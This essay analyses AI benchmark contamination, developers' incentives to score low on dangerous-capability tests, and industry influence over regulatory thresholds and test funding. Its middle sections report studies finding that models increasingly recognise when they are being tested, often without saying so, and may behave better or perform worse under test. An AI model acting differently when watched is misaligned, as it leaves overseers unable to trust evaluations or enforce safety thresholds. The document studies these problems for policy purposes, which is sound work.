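*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually direct check of whether four models that had completed only pretraining could reproduce test questions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. Baidu's model, which *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) introduced on 5 November, often wrote out the test's next questions in order, with the correct answers and a spelling mistake from the original. It reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and 35 per cent of GPQA, a set of hard science questions. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9 per cent of HumanEval and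 none of GPQA.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every question it had reproduced as wrong:

| Model | Original average | Leaked questions counted as wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

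Baidu's model fell from first place to last. The detected leaks could have added at most 16.6 points, because the model might have answered some of those questions correctly anyway. The model reproduced the questions in order, which suggests that the test files themselves were in the training data. This does not show whether Baidu included them on purpose or failed to filter them out.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026), a controlled experiment, gives a better estimate of how much exposure to the answers itself helps. It used 2,048 small programming tasks in which the right choice among four was arbitrary, so no model could work it out. One copy of each model learned the answers to half of the tasks, and a second copy learned the answers to the other half. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points above the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing, and some of the gain remained when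 the tasks were reworded. The effect on an ordinary test could be larger or smaller, since a capable model can work out many of the answers without having seen them.

The evidence on rankings is more reassuring. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that deliberately training older models on test questions raised their accuracy by about 19 percentage points. But when they ranked 47 public models on the original questions and on reworded ones, the order hardly changed, apparently because contamination had helped most of the models about equally. That helps a customer choosing between models, but inflated scores are still a problem for a regulator with a fixed cut-off, because more models pass it.

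Even the smallest gain in the LeakScale experiment, if it applied to GPQA, would add about 0.1 to the capability score that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for the EU. That is twice the margin by which Mistral Large missed their example cut-off. Training on the test would then hurt the developer, because a higher score would bring heavier duties.

Contamination has already made a test tied to a company's safety policy unreliable. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented 500 programming tasks as part of the company's work on measuring autonomy. The ability to complete such tasks was then a key part of the "Medium" risk level in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original solution or exact wording of some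 tasks.

Faulty tasks also lowered scores on the test. Reviewers examined 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model did not reliably solve and found that about 82 of them (59 per cent) were badly described or had checks that rejected correct work. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent. The best models had reached 80.9 per cent, but nobody could tell any longer how much of that was due to skill, and OpenAI stopped reporting the score.

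### When a low score is an advantage

Developers normally want high scores because they attract customers. But a high score on a dangerous-capability test can lead to expensive safeguards, a delayed release or more regulation. The developer then has less reason to look for the model's best performance, and can miss it simply by putting little effort into the test.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) describes an "elicitation gap", in which models that fail a test without tools or special preparation often succeed with them. A low score can therefore result from weak testing even when nobody intends to deceive, as DeepSeek-R1's did in the comparison by Hobbhahn and colleagues. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's promise to account for the resources realistic attackers would have. The reviewers rated this promise fairly highly, but wanted the developer to state how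 much compute it would use. Without a figure, outsiders cannot judge whether the developer has tried hard enough.

Models can also increasingly tell when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and programming sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session 76 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

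A model's unprompted remarks are a poor guide to whether it has noticed that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5, so counting only these remarks would have made the newer model seem less aware. Recognising a test when asked, however, does not mean that a model notices unprompted or behaves differently.

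A model that behaves better or performs worse on dangerous tasks in tests than in real use can stay below a threshold it should have crossed, even if its developer is honest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned because the model so often said it was being tested.

No documented case appears to show a developer deliberately lowering a score, or splitting or shrinking a training run, to stay under a safety threshold. Anthropic's weak elicitation in 2024 could have produced falsely low scores, but the company disclosed it and nothing suggests it was deliberate. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but new training methods are enough to explain this.

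The lack of known cases of gaming is only mildly reassuring. Developers keep many of their compute figures and test records private, so outsiders would seldom notice it. Developers also had fairly little reason to game metrics until recently, because American duties were light and the EU could not yet impose fines. They would have much more reason under a law that could block a release.

### Defences

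Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, so OpenAI now calls for more privately written tests. But anyone who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the developer the questions. On Chatbot Arena, for example, developers that host their own models receive every request made to those models. Each use can therefore make a test less secret, unless the tester runs the model on separate computers or the developer agrees not to keep the questions. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, as xAI's faulty refusal test showed.

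Outside testers have less reason than developers do to want a particular result. They can also refuse to give a verdict, as the evaluator of the test-aware model did. But without enough time and the right access, they may get a lower score from a model than its developer could have, and they may be reluctant to offend a company that can withdraw their access. Like developers, they also have to deal with models that recognise tests. The method used by Li and colleagues may help testers replace the most obvious tests, because it measures how recognisable each one is.

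Using several metrics makes gaming harder only if the rule combines them well. Suppose each of three tests detects 70 per cent of dangerous models, and their errors are independent. If a model must exceed the limit on all three before the rule applies, the rule catches

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34 per cent

of dangerous models. If exceeding any one limit is enough, it catches

1 − (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 97 per cent

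The second rule, which flags a model if any of the three tests does, also produces more false positives. If each test wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless models and their errors are independent, the three together flag 27 per cent. Real tests tend to make some of the same mistakes, so combining them would help less. BIS made this kind of change in 2023, when it began restricting chips that exceeded either of two limits instead of only those that reached both.

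Tests also need regular replacement because, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues, a score becomes less informative as a test ages and more developers see it. A new test can reveal differences that an old one hid. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that leading models within 30 points of one another on an older programming test were spread over 70 points on a new one, DeepSWE. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39 per cent on the old test and zero on the new one.

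The benefit may not last long. GPT-5.5 led DeepSWE in May with 70 per cent. By November, Qin and colleagues found that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 84 per cent of the 89 DeepSWE tasks they tried, but only 68 per cent after small changes to the instructions or starting code. The changes may have made the tasks harder, since Xiao and Cheng found that rewording one benchmark lowered scores by about 21 points even for models they treated as uncontaminated. Still, the drop suggests that some of Kimi's high score came from familiarity with the tasks, six months after the test appeared.

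Altering old tasks takes less work than writing new ones, but both make new scores hard to compare with old ones, as happened with xAI's honesty test. A regulator could run the old and new tests on the same models for a while to find which new score corresponds to the old limit.

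## Who chose the metrics and whom the choices favoured

A developer that helps choose a metric may not need to game it. Developers set four of the seven thresholds in this table for themselves, and company employees helped write the paper that first suggested a fifth, the American compute threshold.

| Metric | Who proposed it | Who can change it | Who measures it | Covered at first | Who gained from later changes |
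|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US training compute, 10^26 | A 2023 white paper with some company co-authors | The Commerce Secretary under the 2023 order; now legislatures | The developer | No known model | Developers with under $500 million in revenue; larger ones, for their smaller models |
| EU training compute, 10^25 | EU negotiators; nobody has published who suggested the number | The European Commission | The developer, which notifies the Commission | GPT-4 and perhaps one to three others | Nobody, as the threshold has not moved |
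| Pace of AI research | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with reviews by METR | No Anthropic model | Anthropic |
| Time horizon | METR | METR | METR | GPT-5, in a risk assessment with no legal force | No clear winner |
| Help with biological weapons | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each for itself | Each company | Each company, with some outside testers | Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, as a precaution | Anthropic, from its 2026 rewording |
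| Lying rate on MASK | xAI, using a test that the Center for AI Safety helped make | xAI | xAI, though anyone could repeat the test | Grok models from August 2025 | xAI |
| Hacking skill and autonomy | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI, if its narrower reading stands |

Developers do the measuring in every case except METR's. They can also change their own thresholds far more easily than anyone can change legal ones. California's legislature would have to pass a bill to change its compute threshold, while xAI only had to publish a new document to change its own.

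### A test for developer influence

Almost any threshold benefits somebody, so finding a developer that benefits from one proves little. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad rules that companies had no part in and good rules that they asked for. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) cites the argument that a rule can match one group's preferences without that group having captured the regulator.

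People disagree about what the public interest requires. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. A narrower question is easier to answer, namely whether the choice of a metric reflects a developer's interest. Four conditions would have to hold:

- The developer had access to the people who made the decision.
- Those people had a workable alternative.
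- They departed from it in the developer's favour.
- Ease of measurement or expert judgement does not explain the choice equally well.

The evidence counts as documented if public records establish all four conditions, and as suggestive if they establish the first three but another explanation remains plausible. It counts as absent if any of the first three lacks good evidence. A company writing its own policy always has access to the decision, so the other conditions matter more for company thresholds.

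Only the narrowing of California's SB 53 is documented. The July 2025 text was a workable alternative. Later amendments removed duties from developers, and the legislature's own analysis attributes those changes to opponents' concerns. Even this is evidence only about the industry as a group, because the analysis does not identify who asked for which change.

Some evidence suggests that companies' interests influenced the original American threshold of 10^26 operations. Employees of companies likely to be covered helped write the white paper, and a threshold of 10^25 would have been just as easy to measure. But officials who wanted advance notice of the next generation of models also had a good reason to set the threshold above the computation used for existing ones.

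The European threshold of 10^25 gets the same grade. Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied governments in the negotiations, and at least one law professor was proposing 10^24. Wei and colleagues, citing a researcher at a European think tank and a news report, add that companies tried to raise the act's compute thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced. They do not name a company or a figure, or establish that the attempts succeeded. The 10^25 threshold also suited the act's stated aim of covering only the most advanced models.

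Among the company thresholds, the case for self-interest is strongest against OpenAI. The company read its text more narrowly than its critics did, although their reading was also workable, and the narrower reading exempted a model that OpenAI was about to release. Ease of measurement cannot explain the choice, because the narrower reading depended on a kind of autonomy that OpenAI could not yet test properly. Expert judgement might explain it, since the narrower reading made sense as a safety rule. The evidence of self-interest is suggestive, and would be conclusively documented only if internal papers showed that OpenAI had originally meant what its critics say.

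Anthropic's changes may also have favoured the company, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. In February 2026 it dropped the lower of its two AI research levels, which it was finding hard to show its models had not reached. It also dropped the safety argument that a model at that level would have required. The remaining threshold is no easier to measure. Anthropic's rewording of the biological threshold is easier to defend, because the old text, read literally, already covered many ordinary models.

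xAI's case is mixed. MASK was a poor test of whether people could lose control of a model, which is a good reason to stop relying on it, but not to remove every numerical limit. xAI also gained little immediately, since its latest model at the time was well below the MASK limit. This evidence is suggestive but weak.

AI companies give METR free access to their models, but nobody has shown that the companies influenced METR's choice of time horizon as a metric or that the choice favoured them. METR's time-horizon chart has helped campaigners who want to slow AI development.

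### Burdening rivals or escaping duties

Critics accuse developers of two nearly opposite things. The first is that large laboratories promoted compute thresholds and tests for catastrophic risk to burden their competitors. According to Wei and colleagues, most people who talk about capture in AI mean something like this, that established companies support strict rules, such as licensing, that keep newcomers out. They cite accusations of capture from within the industry, including from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. They question the sincerity of some of these accusations, because the accusers also stood to gain from weaker rules.

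One argument is that officials ask AI companies for advice because the companies know more about AI than they do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that the dominant firms giving this advice have a stake in the rules. The resulting rules cost a small company proportionally more. If testing, lawyers and audits cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, a company with sales of $5 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on them, and one with sales of $20 million would spend 25 per cent. As training runs grow, a fixed compute threshold will also cover more small companies.

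Developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, may have a bigger problem, because safeguards such as filters and identity checks work only while the developer controls access to the model. In their estimates of harm from hacking, Anterola and colleagues give ordinary public access an exposure of 1. They note that publishing the weights can raise it above 1, because users can copy the model and remove its safety features. Their illustrative exposure limit for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview was about 0.015. If that limit became law, no developer could publish the weights of such a model, but a company that sold access to approved customers might still comply.

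The other accusation is that developers kept thresholds high and wording loose to escape duties themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory and Bareis (2023) each make a version of it, as does the Midas Project in its dispute with OpenAI. In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, written three days before the European deal, Bareis argued that the codes of conduct proposed by France, Germany and Italy would shift compliance costs from the largest AI companies to the thousands of smaller firms and public agencies that adapt their models.

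On this view, a company benefits most from a threshold that no current model reaches, or one that only the company can interpret. It can then support regulation in public while giving up little. If a model comes close to the threshold, the company can reword it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* offers some support for this view. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept, and some had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Several judge their own risks relative to their competitors', which could let standards slip across the industry.

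These facts help separate the two accusations:

| Fact | Burdening rivals | Escaping duties |
|---|---|---|
| The 10^26 threshold was above every known model in 2023 | Fits poorly, as it burdened nobody at first | Fits |
| American laws exempt companies with low revenue from the heaviest duties | Does not fit | Fits only for small developers |
| SB 53 came to leave out large developers' smaller models | Does not fit | Fits |
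| DeepSeek-V3, a strong rival with public weights, is below both compute thresholds | Does not fit | Neutral |
| OpenAI called for licences in 2023, and Anthropic supported SB 53 | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards when they could not rule out a danger | Neutral | Does not fit |

The second accusation explains the seven cases better, particularly the later changes. The effects of the rules so far give less support to the first. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, observes that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. But it adds that large firms have often used existing rules to their advantage. A threshold that burdened nobody in 2023 could also burden start-ups in 2030.

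A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which costs them little and forces competitors to match it. This would explain why Anthropic, which had published a safety framework in 2023, supported a law requiring others to publish one. A sincere belief that every developer needs a framework would also explain it, and Anthropic's support does not show which motive mattered more.

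### One bill, both accusations

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Critics attacked it from both directions.

David Sacks, a technology investor and President Trump's former AI czar, objected to the bill's compute threshold. Under the heading "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", he wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. A month earlier, he had argued that letting people harmed by a product sue its maker, known as product liability, was better than any system of government approval, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI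 to slow down*.

Safety advocates thought the draft was too weak. It would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)).

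Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft bill did not also tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

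Both criticisms could be correct, because they concern different parts of the bill. A compute threshold determines how many developers a law covers, and the powers and exceptions determine how much those developers must do. A low threshold with light duties would suit a large company that already met those duties but still be a nuisance to a smaller one. That combination would fit the staffer's explanation better than either accusation alone.

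The draft does not prove that Anthropic had this aim. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on security, loss of containment and automated AI research better than those of the FRONTIER Act. He thinks the company was mainly protecting itself after the executive branch targeted it. Anthropic defended the draft as a set of sensible policies it had advocated since June, but conceded that the language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

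Distrust of rules written by the laboratories persists. Noah (2026) argued in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that the government should regulate AI but not let Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules. Amodei's next proposals were coolly received outside his company, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One argued that barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The other thought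 AI companies had no use for such barriers until they had successful products. The second reason is now out of date, because about five companies have enough revenue for the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

Experts identified agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 of the interviews, more than for any other channel. Agenda-setting means shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider, and choosing the metrics is one way to do it. The former congressional staffer said that companies "prefer to have fights in the … technical weeds" and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Another expert thought that announcements such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had in effect set the agenda for regulation. SB 53 later made company frameworks a legal requirement, which supports this view.

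Most of the experts interviewed did not think companies had captured American AI policy. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before California or the EU began enforcing any of these rules. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how companies seek influence than of how often they succeed.

Companies have more access than other groups. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. That year, 77 per cent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry. But access meets only the first condition of the test, and neither figure covers what the companies asked for.

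In a newer study, Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, and universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The reverse would be expected if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

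This does little to show how lawmakers chose the compute thresholds. EU negotiators agreed on theirs in closed talks, and California's legislature itself amended SB 53. A company can also persuade lawmakers in a private meeting without citing anything, especially if only it has the relevant data.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a much darker view, treating capture as an emergency. They identified 27 ways companies can capture regulation or public debate, and found 249 examples in 100 news articles about the final EU AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications. They state that the study does not measure how much capture occurs. A count of examples in news articles cannot do so, because it shows what journalists reported, not whether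 a company's argument changed a rule.

### Who pays for the tests

Developers can also influence a metric by paying for the test behind it. The best-documented example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2 per cent of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved just over 25 per cent. Epoch AI did not disclose OpenAI's financial support for the benchmark until then.

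OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 FrontierMath problems. It also had the solutions to all but a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising in January 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Other developers had neither the problems nor the solutions, and Epoch AI could not share them without OpenAI's written permission.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was paying. They had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules to keep the problems from leaking, such as not discussing them by email. A contractor for Epoch AI complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that its contract with OpenAI had prevented the group from naming its funder until around the time of o3's launch. The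 contract allowed the group to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but it had not done so consistently (Fortune, 2025).

The first three conditions of the test hold. OpenAI negotiated the terms, Epoch AI could have kept more of the solutions private, and the arrangement gave OpenAI access that its rivals lacked. Cost is a plausible alternative explanation for the funding, since Epoch AI had approached several potential funders and one commenter on the post estimated the bill at $400,000 to $2 million. But cost doesn't explain the secrecy, and Besiroglu acknowledged that the group should have negotiated harder. The claim that the terms served OpenAI's interest is therefore close to documented.

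OpenAI's access could have raised o3's score if the company had trained on the problems, or had tested many experimental versions on them and kept the methods that worked best. No evidence has emerged that it did either. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the score was legitimate, but the group had not yet verified it.

The 50 problems with private solutions can expose only a large distortion. A model able to solve 25 per cent of such problems would usually score between about 13 and 37 per cent on a set of 50, so a developer that had inflated its main score by five points would probably not be caught.

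No law or safety framework discussed here uses FrontierMath as a trigger, but its funding is relevant to any law or framework that relies on outside tests. Epoch AI also produces the combined index that Anterola and colleagues want auditors to use to measure the pace of AI progress. An auditor would need to know who paid for each test in such an index and which developers had seen the answers. Public funding for tests would reduce the dependence on companies, which is also why Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for auditors.

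### What the metrics leave out

None of the seven thresholds depends on how many people use a model or on harm to their rights. The European Commission can consider the number of users when it designates a model individually, but only the compute threshold applies automatically. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and damage from a single incident. A model that unfairly rejected 100,000 job applicants over a year would probably not meet that definition.

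The European Parliament had pressed for wider checks on fundamental rights, but Birhane and colleagues complain that successive drafts of the EU's code of practice weakened such protections until they became optional. An AI ethics researcher whom Wei and colleagues interviewed objected more broadly to companies' choice of metrics. The researcher said that companies treat demographic variety in generated text and images as the "holy grail" of ethics, although it is a tiny part of the problem. That metric leaves out AI's effects on jobs, inequality and democratic control.

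It is reasonable to treat rights separately because whether a model discriminates depends heavily on how an employer or police force uses it, and the AI Act has separate rules for uses such as hiring. A single score for rights would also have to combine very different harms, such as surveillance and unfair lending. Expert judgement therefore explains the omission of rights at least as well as developers' interests do.

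Leaving out the number of users is harder to justify, because that number is much easier to obtain than an estimate of the risk from biological weapons. Companies with popular chatbots, including some whose models are not the most capable, gain from the omission because a threshold based on users would mainly affect them. A law could use training compute as a trigger before release and the number of users afterwards. The best defence of the omission, that user numbers come too late to give a warning before release, is therefore a reason to have both triggers.
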